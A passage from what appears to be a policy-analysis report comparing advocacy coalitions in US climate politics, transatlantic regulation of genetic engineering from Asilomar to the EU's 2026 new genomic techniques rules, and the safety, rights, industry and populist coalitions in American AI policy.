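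All three statements concern regulation, so this network cannot show whether speakers agreed about the science. In *Where does political polarization come from?*, Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld (2013) found growing agreement on the science in the hearings, but speakers remained divided over economic effects and over which policy instrument to use.

Newspaper coverage showed almost the opposite. Kukkonen, Ylä-Anttila and Broadbent (2017), in *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States*, coded 1,410 statements by 332 organisations in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and *USA Today* in 2007 and 2008. They built one network from general beliefs about whether human-caused climate change is real, whether the environment should come before the economy, and whether government should regulate industry. They built another from views on cap and trade, car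 efficiency standards and renewable energy.

They calculated each network's modularity to see whether it contained separate camps. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected by chance if every organisation kept the same number of links. Suppose four organisations form two pairs, with one link inside each pair and none between them. All the links are inside groups, and half would be expected there by chance, so modularity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding one link between the pairs reduces the share inside groups to two thirds, so modularity falls to 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17. Researchers usually take a value above 0.4 as a sign of distinct groups.

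The network of general beliefs scored 0.474 and split into three coalitions:

- The economy coalition included the Republican Party, the Bush administration, fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks. It made 97 per cent of the statements rejecting climate science and 90 per cent of those opposing regulation.
- The ecology coalition included environmental groups, the Democratic Party, state governments and international bodies. It made 98 per cent of the statements in favour of regulation.
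- The science coalition consisted mainly of universities, which defended the research and mostly kept out of arguments about priorities.

The network of policy proposals scored only 0.265, and no coalitions emerged from it. Eighty per cent of the organisations that discussed cap and trade supported it. Kukkonen and her co-authors suggest that it appealed to both sides because it would give environmental groups a limit on emissions and businesses a market. Many companies also expected some regulation and preferred permits to a carbon tax. In January 2007 ten companies joined environmental groups in asking for federal limits. One of the companies, Duke Energy, was then seeking permits for new coal plants.

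The hearings and the newspapers may differ because people adapt their arguments to their audience. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, cite research in which the same American political figures took different positions on the same questions in surveys, in testimony and on social media. In the press, the same coalition made both scientific and economic arguments. Few companies attacked the science themselves, while think tanks, conservative Christian groups and the Republican Party did so more often.

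The agreement on cap and trade did not last. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The Tea Party, a conservative movement hostile to taxes and regulation, helped Republicans retake the House in 2010, and arguments about the credibility of climate science became prominent again.

Leifeld and Fisher then asked whether the division had widened steadily or had risen and fallen with events. They coded 1,150 pieces of congressional testimony and 5,256 newspaper articles from Florida, Nevada, North Carolina and Ohio, mostly from Barack Obama's second term. Polarisation in Congress peaked between May and September 2015, around the release of the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule to cut emissions from power plants. It was low again by the summer of 2016, during an election campaign. Typhoon Haiyan, the cold wave of January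 2014 and new international scientific reports all came during quiet periods in Congress. Leifeld and Fisher argue that politicians play up their differences when they have an opponent to blame, which is not the case after a typhoon.

Their polarisation score rises with the number of participants, so it partly measures how busy the debate was. They also matched events to peaks by eye and had no direct evidence of politicians' motives. Even so, the pattern gives some reason to doubt that disasters put problems on the agenda without help from political actors.

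### What the funding studies measured

The best-known study of funding for opposition to climate action is Brulle's *Institutionalizing delay* (2014). Brulle, a sociologist, used tax records from 2003 to 2010 to study 91 organisations that opposed it. Their combined income was just over $900 million a year, of which he could trace about $64 million to foundations. The $900 million included the entire income of large think tanks that also work on taxes, defence and health care, so some press reports overstated the spending when they treated the whole sum as money spent against climate policy.

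Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, tried to correct for this. They collected more than 615,000 documents from the websites of 128 organisations and used a topic model, a program that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, to find those mainly about climate or energy. They then multiplied each organisation's yearly spending by the share of its documents on those subjects, which gave a total of about $36 million a year between 2003 and 2018, compared with average total contributions of $616 million. They give the climate share as about 8 per cent, although those two figures imply about 6 per cent.

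This is a much better estimate of climate spending than total income, but it could be too high or too low. A web page may cost almost nothing to produce, and an expensive private briefing for senators may leave no document. The topic model counted writing on energy as well as climate, and the sample left out trade associations and companies' own lobbying.

The estimate is also difficult to use to explain political change. It rises whenever these groups write more about climate, which they would naturally do when Congress is considering a bill, so a rise during a legislative fight may be a response to that fight. The estimate peaked at $57 million in 2012 and then declined, although total contributions to the same groups were about as high in 2018 as in 2012.

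One per cent of the foundations gave 67 per cent of the grants that Brulle and colleagues could trace. But 74 per cent of all contributions came from donors they could not identify, and some of the traceable grants passed through Donors Trust and a related fund, which keep their donors anonymous. Conservative foundations supported the same organisations year after year, whereas progressive foundations tended to pay for individual projects. Steady support provides a coalition with staff, expertise and contacts to use when a bill appears, even if no grant mentions climate.

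Farrell's *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) examined 40,785 texts, totalling more than 39 million words, that 164 such organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. Farrell, also a sociologist, used tax data to identify which organisations had taken money from ExxonMobil or from foundations linked to the Koch family, who own Koch Industries. According to DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate misinformation, 84 of the 164 had done so. Funded organisations were more likely to produce polarising texts. Over time, their writing also gave more prominence to certain themes, including claims that climate change is a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is beneficial.

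Farrell recorded funding as a yes-or-no variable, so a think tank with one small grant counted the same as one that depended on the donor. Organisations in his unfunded group may have received money from other companies. He told Bloomberg that he chose ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations as "reliable indicators of a much larger effort of corporate lobbying". They may be, but using them as a proxy makes it harder to tell what the comparison between funded and unfunded groups measures.

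In a companion paper, Farrell (2015) mapped the ties between the same 164 organisations and 4,556 individuals. Funded organisations more often lay on the shortest paths connecting others in the network, which suggests they could pass on ideas and contacts. Eco-Business pointed out in *Corporate clout backs climate deniers* that the most influential organisations were not necessarily those with the most money. Having one of these donors at all mattered more than the size of the gift, but the same pattern would appear if donors sought out organisations that were already well connected. Farrell also measured how closely the organisations' wording matched that of news coverage and political texts. Similar wording does not show who copied whom, since a think tank may be repeating a senator's argument.

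There is little data for finer comparisons. Coan and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, wanted to link particular donors to particular claims, but had only 14 observations after combining their texts with Brulle's funding records.

### Did money create the division?

Oil company funding may lead a think tank to attack climate regulation, or the company may choose to fund think tanks that already do. Farrell's results fit both explanations. Comparing the same organisations before and after a grant could help to distinguish them, but donations are hard to track in climate politics. Brulle's 2014 study found that traceable gifts from ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations dwindled after 2007, while grants through Donors Trust, which keeps its donors anonymous, grew. Outsiders cannot tell whether a particular donor stopped giving or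 began giving anonymously.

Even if a grant changed what a think tank wrote, that would not show that it changed what Congress did. Brulle and Farrell measured income, publications and connections, but neither tested whether funding affected hearings or votes. They also did not measure environmental groups' funding, so their work can't show which side had more money. The same gaps affect claims about AI, including claims that a foundation bought officials' attention or that talk of extinction drew their attention away from present harms.

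There is a reasonable case that funding created much of the division. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of research on climate disinformation, cites a study of 141 books promoting environmental scepticism that were published between 1972 and 2005. Conservative think tanks had links to 130 of them. Without those think tanks, Republican politicians would have had far fewer sceptical sources to cite. Republican support for cap and trade in 2007 and 2008 also suggests that conservative values alone did not determine the party's position. American debate also differed from debate elsewhere. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion*, a 2014 review, describes a comparison in which American newspapers used twice as much language suggesting uncertainty as Spanish ones.

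Other evidence suggests that funding amplified a division that would have formed anyway. Limits on carbon dioxide threaten jobs and profits in states that produce or burn a lot of coal, and they require regulation of a kind that many conservatives dislike on principle. Leifeld and Fisher cite work by Merkley and Stecula in which Republican voters responded to cues from Democratic leaders by moving the other way, a reaction that doesn't require donor funding. The division also exists outside the United States. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026) studied eight countries in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* and found a wider ideological gap among politicians than among citizens.

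The effect of think-tank funding is hard to isolate even between 2008 and 2010, which should be the best test because Republican support for cap and trade collapsed then. In the same period, Obama took office and made climate legislation a Democratic priority, unemployment roughly doubled, the Tea Party emerged, and conservative groups stepped up their opposition. It is safer to conclude that funding amplified the party division than that it caused it. Economic interests and party competition can explain why a conflict arose, while funding helps to explain why opponents of regulation had arguments and organisations ready when it did. It is unclear how much longer the Republican supporters of cap and trade would have held out without that opposition.

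### Courts, states and the Environmental Protection Agency

Fisher and her co-authors counted 341 bills, resolutions and amendments on climate change introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2008, so the subject was on the agenda. Supporters of climate legislation lacked the votes to pass it, and many of them looked for institutions where they would not need to win a vote.

In 1999 a group of environmental and technology organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act, a law Congress wrote mainly with smog and soot in mind. The agency refused in 2003, relying partly on the Supreme Court's ruling against the FDA in the 2000 tobacco case. Massachusetts, other states and several environmental groups sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court rejected the comparison with tobacco by five votes to four, because the EPA could limit emissions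 without banning cars. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act. The EPA therefore had to decide whether they endanger public health or welfare, or give a reason based on the law for not deciding.

In December 2009, under Obama, the EPA issued its endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding required the agency to set emission standards for new vehicles, and the agency later drew on it when regulating power plants. Advocates had obtained through the Supreme Court and the EPA some of the regulation they could not get through the Senate.

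Supporters of climate policy also turned to the states. Ten eastern states joined a programme to cap power-plant emissions, California pressed for stricter rules of its own, and the head of the Kansas health department tried to block a coal-fired plant because of its carbon dioxide emissions. Opponents worked through the states too. Ohio froze its renewable energy standards for two years in 2014, and North Carolina passed a law in 2015 to limit how the Clean Power Plan would apply there. Congress voted to block the plan and Obama vetoed the resolution, but the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016 and it never took effect.

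Congress passed a large climate law in 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, but it relied mainly on subsidies and no Republican voted for it. Limits on carbon dioxide still depended on the EPA, and a new president could change the agency's policy without a vote in Congress.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA, under Donald Trump, rescinded the endangerment finding for vehicles. A coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged the decision in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Environmental and public health groups also accused the agency of failing to follow proper procedures (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

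The timing of the case matters because a future administration could reverse the decision again. In April the appeals court set dates for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. At the end of July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause, saying the EPA had replaced the analysis behind one of its justifications after the public had commented on the original. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), a blogger who opposes climate regulation, says he thinks this reason is trivial and suspects the challengers of stalling. In an earlier post, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, he had suggested that the court might delay until a Democratic president could take office in 2029.

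On 14 September the EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to remove the remaining greenhouse gas standards for them. States, cities and health groups have sued over the repeal (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). Communities in Colorado are seeking compensation for climate damage under state law, and the Supreme Court has been asked to decide whether federal law blocks their claims. If the communities win, local governments could pursue such claims even if the EPA stopped regulating greenhouse gases.

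## Genetic engineering and its different agendas in Europe and America

American farmers have grown genetically modified (GM) maize and soya on a large scale since the mid-1990s. European farmers have grown almost none, although regulators on both sides of the Atlantic read much the same research. Governments dealing with genetic engineering first had to decide what the danger was, whereas the climate dispute in Congress was mostly about whether to act on a known one. American officials came to ask whether each product was safe to eat or plant, while European officials asked whether the technique itself called for special caution. A group of molecular biologists had defined the danger in their own way before officials in either place did.

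### What the scientists at Asilomar discussed

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected and he dropped the plan. Within two years researchers were joining DNA from quite different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to suspend experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. The pause lasted until February 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume.

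According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg himself drew up the final guest list for the Asilomar meeting. It had about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists, and nobody attended on behalf of an organisation. Sixteen journalists agreed to file no stories until the meeting was over.

The participants at the Asilomar conference concentrated on keeping dangerous organisms inside the laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk of each experiment. These ranged from a ban on eating and smoking in the laboratory to air locks and showers on the way out. Riskier work would also require weakened bacteria that could barely survive elsewhere. The participants put off a few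 experiments altogether, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They said little about industry, medicine and agriculture except that serious problems might arise later. The day after the meeting, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted their provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

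The organisers deliberately kept some subjects out of the meeting. David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, opened it by saying that biological weapons were a very serious issue but that the meeting was not designed to deal with them. One working group nevertheless drafted a call for a treaty against military use. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the organisers left this call out of their statement because participants disagreed about whether it raised a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry. By then, the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme that used recombinant DNA.

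*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that the conference's agenda explicitly excluded ethics and that nobody discussed patents or the effects on farmers and consumers. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

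Some of this narrowing reflected Berg's own preferences. At a 1971 summer school in Sicily, students argued until midnight about the ethics of engineering human beings, though Berg would rather have talked about health hazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of German and American debates, finds that American discussion as a whole also shifted after Asilomar from the morality of altering people to the accidental release of microbes.

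Many of Asilomar's leaders met again 25 years later and agreed that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. This account comes from an article carried by the Genetic Literacy Project, written by the reunion's convener, who was one of the few non-scientists at Asilomar. The scientists also made a real sacrifice, since the restrictions on their own research were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. But they had an interest in settling the matter themselves. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about liability and outside regulators, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had begun.

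Experts who call for restraint also define the risk, and they are likely to choose one they know how to measure and control. They may still be sincere, and right about the risk they have chosen. Critics made a related complaint about the AI researchers and executives who signed open letters in 2023.

### The Cambridge City Council steps in

In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the riskier genetic engineering experiments. Opponents, including some of Harvard's own biologists, found an ally in the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years. The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July, which MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records. Vellucci told the scientists there to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

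The NIH had just issued its full guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. It also set up a review board of residents. Cambridge Day reports that none had experience in biological research. One was a nun who worked as a nurse, and another was a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides much as a jury would, and agreed that the research should go ahead under stricter safeguards.

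The resulting ordinance, passed by the Cambridge City Council (1977), required laboratories to train their staff and write a safety manual for a new city biohazards committee to review. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

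Moving the debate to the city council changed who decided more than it changed the subject. A city has authority over public health, so the council could deal with laboratory accidents, but it had no power over patents or biological weapons. Still, residents now had a permanent say, and they used it to go further than the NIH, whose guidelines bound only institutions that took its money, so most companies could ignore them. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council had revived the review board that year to look at commercial production.

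The rules did not drive the industry away. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credits the hearings with helping Cambridge become the world's centre of biotechnology research. Settled rules may have reassured investors, though Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway.

### Regulating the product or the process

Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." But their evident self-restraint weakened the case for a law, and the essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that many of them intended that effect.

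By the 1980s researchers wanted to release modified organisms outdoors, which the containment rules were not meant to cover. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The activist Jeremy Rifkin had brought the case under a general environmental law that did not mention genetic engineering.

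Two years later the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its premise was that genetic engineering was not dangerous in itself, so agencies should judge each product by its characteristics and intended use, under laws they already enforced. Maize that produced its own insecticide, for instance, went to the EPA as a pesticide, to the Department of Agriculture as a possible plant pest and to the FDA as food. The framework did not need a vote in Congress, so opponents never had a bill to fight over.

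The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), made the opposite choice in 1990. Its directive on deliberate release required authorisation for any genetically modified organism (GMO) because of how the organism was made.

| | United States, from 1986 | European Community, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The product's use or characteristics | The use of genetic modification |
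| Who decides | Existing federal agencies | National authorities and the European Commission, with votes by governments |
| What an opponent can do | Sue an agency for failing to apply existing law | Persuade a government to vote against approval or impose a temporary ban |
| Food labels | Required only if the food itself differs in some important way | Required for many GM foods from the late 1990s |

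Americans who disliked GM crops because a few companies would own the seed patents, or who wanted to know how their food was made, had no agency to complain to. They had to recast their objections as claims about toxicity, allergies or environmental damage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* argues that such disputes become intractable because people are using science to argue about something else. European law also confined the formal assessment to health and the environment, but it created a legal category that politicians could later use to impose labelling rules and bans. It also gave national governments a vote they could cast for political reasons.

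The usual labels, "product-based" for American regulation and "process-based" for European, exaggerate the difference between the two. The US Department of Agriculture often decided whether to review a plant based on part of the process, whether the developer had used DNA from a plant pest. European regulators also assessed each product separately. AI laws involve the same choice. A threshold for the computing power used in training is process-based, a rule for hiring software is product-based, and the EU AI Act uses both.

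### The European halt, 1998 to 2004

After years of saying that beef was safe, the British government admitted in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". That autumn the first American shipments of GM soya reached European ports, mixed with ordinary soya. Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned against them, and consumer groups demanded labels. Early in 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize although most national governments had objected.

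Campaigners also pressured supermarkets. British chains sold much of their food under their own names, so a shopper who found GM soya in a ready meal would blame the supermarket rather than Monsanto, the American company that had developed the soya. In 1998 Iceland, a frozen-food chain, promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Its larger competitors and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé followed within about a year. These companies gave up very little, because GM soya was no cheaper or tastier for their customers.

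In October 1998, the EU approved its last GM crops before a halt in approvals. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. No law imposed a moratorium, but applications stopped getting through.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the halt in 2003. The EU adopted its labelling and tracing rules that year, and in May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. The WTO panel did not rule until 2006. It found that the EU had caused undue delay and that six countries had imposed bans without an adequate risk assessment, but it did not decide whether GM food was safe. The complaint may have hurried the Commission, but the EU had also met the blocking governments' main demand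 by adopting the new rules, so trade pressure was not the only reason the halt ended.

BSE helps explain why official assurances about GM food persuaded so few Europeans, but it does less to explain which governments blocked approvals. Britain had by far the most BSE cases, yet its government supported GM crops and did not join the five that blocked approvals, even as British supermarkets were removing GM products from their shelves.

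### Coalitions, institutions and culture

Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins, in a 2003 article on agricultural biotechnology, attribute the transatlantic difference to the strength and unity of interest groups. Public concern and the EU's several levels of government gave influence to European campaigners, who split food processors and retailers from the biotechnology companies. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers stayed united. Rachel Schurman and William Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) examines the European split more closely. Supermarkets were competing for shoppers' trust, which made them vulnerable to activists. Monsanto's managers thought of farmers as their customers and paid little attention to the people who would eat the crops.

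Jasanoff puts more weight on political culture. Her *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares the United States, Britain and Germany and argues that each has its own established way of deciding which claims to knowledge deserve public trust. On this account, Americans regulated products because they were used to leaving new technology to the market and settling disputes afterwards in court. Supermarkets and activists became involved only after each country had decided what kind of thing biotechnology was.

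The timing supports both accounts. Europe's directive regulating the process of genetic engineering came six years before the soya shipments, so the retailers' revolt cannot explain it. But shifting alliances better explain why approvals stopped in 1999, because European institutions and culture had hardly changed since 1996.

Events in the United States also favour the coalition account. Monsanto stopped selling its insect-resistant potato in 2001 after fast-food chains and potato processors turned away from it, although federal regulators had approved it. In 2004 it shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat because American farmers feared losing their export customers. American regulation and political culture had not changed, but in these cases the buyers objected. In medicine, Europeans accepted insulin made by GM bacteria with much less fuss. A general European distrust of gene technology would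 not explain this, though Jasanoff's argument is subtler than that.

A company's customers can therefore divide its industry even where regulators are friendly. These buyers may act out of fear for their own reputations or sales, even if they don't share the campaigners' beliefs. An AI company could face the same problem if hospitals, schools or insurers refused its products.

### Whether scientists took sides

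The advocacy coalition framework treats scientists as political actors much like any others. *Scientific Credibility, Disagreement, and Error Costs in 17 Biotechnology Policy Subsystems* (Montpetit, 2011) tested this with a survey of people involved in biotechnology policy. Montpetit found that harsh political conflict affected scientists' ability to give credible advice. He also found that scientists disagreed with one another more than other participants did, and concluded that the framework may underestimate their part in political divisions.

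The survey is good evidence that scientists are not neutral referees, but weaker evidence that their disagreements followed coalition lines, because people can disagree a great deal without forming two camps. Millstone et al. (2015) argue that scientific and policy debates about genetic engineering do not divide into two camps. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) suggests that scientific and political disagreement become linked because research supplies each side with its own legitimate facts. For example, a molecular biologist may show that an inserted gene works as intended, while an ecologist shows that the plant's pollen travels further than expected. Both findings can be correct, and each will appeal to a different coalition.

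Montpetit's results also cast some doubt on the near-unanimity at Asilomar, where only four or five people voted against the final statement. If scientists usually disagree this much about biotechnology, the agreement probably resulted partly from who was invited and from the restricted agenda.

### New genomic techniques

The process-based approach became harder to maintain when researchers developed tools such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with new mutagenesis techniques fell under the GMO rules. The European Commission proposed separate rules for such plants in 2023. When the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, adopted its position, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria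 and Germany abstained. Parliament approved the regulation on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the Commission says the old rules cover these plants until then.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the two categories the regulation creates. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come about through conventional breeding. These plants are exempt from GMO law once the authorities have verified that they meet this description. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, as well as plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides, however small the change. Plants in category 2 still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label.

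In a press release published in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Parliament described this as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made. That brings Europe closer to the American approach, but how a plant was made still matters, because seed bags must identify category 1 plants and organic farmers may not use them. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route to approval.

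The food industry was less divided this time. Thirty European agri-food organisations welcomed the regulation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). The main opposition within the industry came from organic and GM-free producers, who promise customers that their food contains no GMOs. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's GM-free food sector, says the rules create major obstacles for these producers. This fits Bernauer and Meins's argument that regulation depends on whether producers stay united, but concern about competitiveness and drought may have mattered just as much, as may the smaller genetic changes involved.

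Labelling matters to both sides for the same reason. Category 1 food will carry no label in the shops, so it will be hard for shoppers to refuse, and supermarkets will have less reason to worry about stocking it. The campaign of the late 1990s would have been much harder to run under these rules.

After losing the votes, opponents turned to legal challenges. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported on 23 September that Slovakia is suing Parliament and the Council before the Court of Justice, and that a German organic plant-breeding association and others have brought a separate case before the EU's General Court. The Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation, has complained to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a United Nations agreement on public participation in environmental decisions.

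SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the Slovak case, relies on the 2018 ruling that these plants are GMOs. But that ruling interpreted a directive, which Parliament and the Council can change. The challengers will need to show that the new rules breach higher law, such as the precautionary principle in the EU treaties.

Scientists are on both sides of this dispute too. The Slovak Academy of Sciences publicly supported the regulation while the Slovak government was preparing to sue. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of genetic engineering, replied in *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation* that no scientific argument supported it.

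## The coalitions in AI policy, their beliefs and their funders

Most organisations that try to influence American AI policy belong to one of three loose coalitions. The safety coalition is most concerned about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and the rights coalition about discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. The industry and market coalition gives priority to innovation and light regulation. Populists on the left and right share some demands with the first two coalitions but belong to neither.

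| Group | Policy core belief | Typical organisations and people | Preferred remedy | Preferred venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety coalition | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and companies will not prevent it unaided | Future of Life Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anthropic on some questions | Testing, reporting and security rules for frontier models; for some, a halt | Congress, state legislatures, international summits |
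| Rights coalition | AI already harms people and strengthens a few companies | AI Now Institute, Distributed AI Research Institute, civil liberties groups | Audits, notices to people affected, bans on some uses | Courts, agencies, city councils, state legislatures |
| Industry and market coalition | AI's benefits are large, and early rules would slow them and help China | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, TechNet, OpenAI on many questions | Existing law, voluntary standards, one light national law | White House, Congress |
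| Left populists | Too few people control AI, and workers will pay for it | Teachers' unions, progressive members of Congress | Limits on corporate power and data centres | Elections, local government |
| Right populists | AI threatens jobs, families and local communities | Humans First, Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley | Limits on children's chatbots and data centres | Congress, state and local government |

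Much of the safety coalition came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The coalition's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sharply criticised the leading AI-risk institute in 2012 and changed his mind over the following years. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the field's growth after he changed his mind.

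The rights coalition includes civil liberties groups, consumer groups and critical scholars. Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* states a common belief in this coalition, that good regulation requires no trade-off between rights and innovation. These groups often rely on laws older than AI, which agencies and courts can enforce without a new statute. Such laws can also serve the safety coalition. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent AI security incidents as part of a consumer protection investigation (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

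The industry and market coalition has the best access to the current White House. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, notes in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that the heads of Meta and Nvidia sit on the president's AI advisory council. The investor Marc Andreessen is also a member. The coalition has a centre-left wing too, which includes the trade group Chamber of Progress. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, Saunders describes a paper in which the group argues that hostility to technology companies has cost Democrats votes.

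The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes right-wing populists who worry about displaced workers, harm to children and the power of an unaccountable elite, but are sometimes vague in their proposals on jobs. Their opponents within the Republican Party are technology investors and libertarians. Bannon, a former Trump adviser, conceded in The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* that these "accelerationists" had by far the stronger coalition on paper. One source told Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that Humans First had no influence in the White House.

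Left populists, by contrast, object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. Some also look for allies on the right. Axios reported that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance. Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach*, suggests that a division between populists and defenders of institutions fits American politics well. He adds that Trump, a populist, has disrupted this division with an AI order that favours economic elites.

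### Why researchers count different numbers of coalitions

Researchers who applied the advocacy coalition framework to American AI policy under Joe Biden found two coalitions: "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. They concluded that the first group had succeeded in keeping regulation limited. Dividing people by whether they want more or less regulation puts a campaigner against biased hiring software on the same side as someone who fears human extinction. Such a division also tends to produce two camps, as Leifeld warned about coding a single measure.

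Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three groups: people who warn of extinction, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. They chose the groups in advance and read one founding text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls for an "off switch" and international control. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats regulation as an obstacle to abundance. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. The contrasts are real, but this method could not have revealed a fourth group, and manifestos tend to exaggerate the differences between groups. A company like Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe while building frontier models, fits none of the three groups.

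*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide, lists six groups: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Gage set out to explain AI politics around the 2026 midterm elections, so she gives more weight to party and money and splits the populists in two. Her Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns, so they may be closer to the framework's brokers than to a coalition.

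*AI Discourse Analyzed* identified five groups by a different method. It used AI to summarise the views in recent tweets from about 740 prominent accounts, then clustered the summaries. One cluster, the "Open Source Democratizers", has no equivalent on the other maps, and no cluster has a populist label. A sample of well-known people in AI would miss a county group fighting a data centre. In the EU's 2020 consultation, beliefs cut across industry, civil society and public authorities, which is another reason not to sort actors by type of organisation.

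The number of coalitions researchers find therefore depends on which questions they ask, whose statements they collect and whether they define the groups beforehand. Three coalitions and two populist groups are a convenient way to describe the field, but most of these maps record only beliefs, not whether the people who hold them coordinate.

### Disagreements about facts, values and remedies

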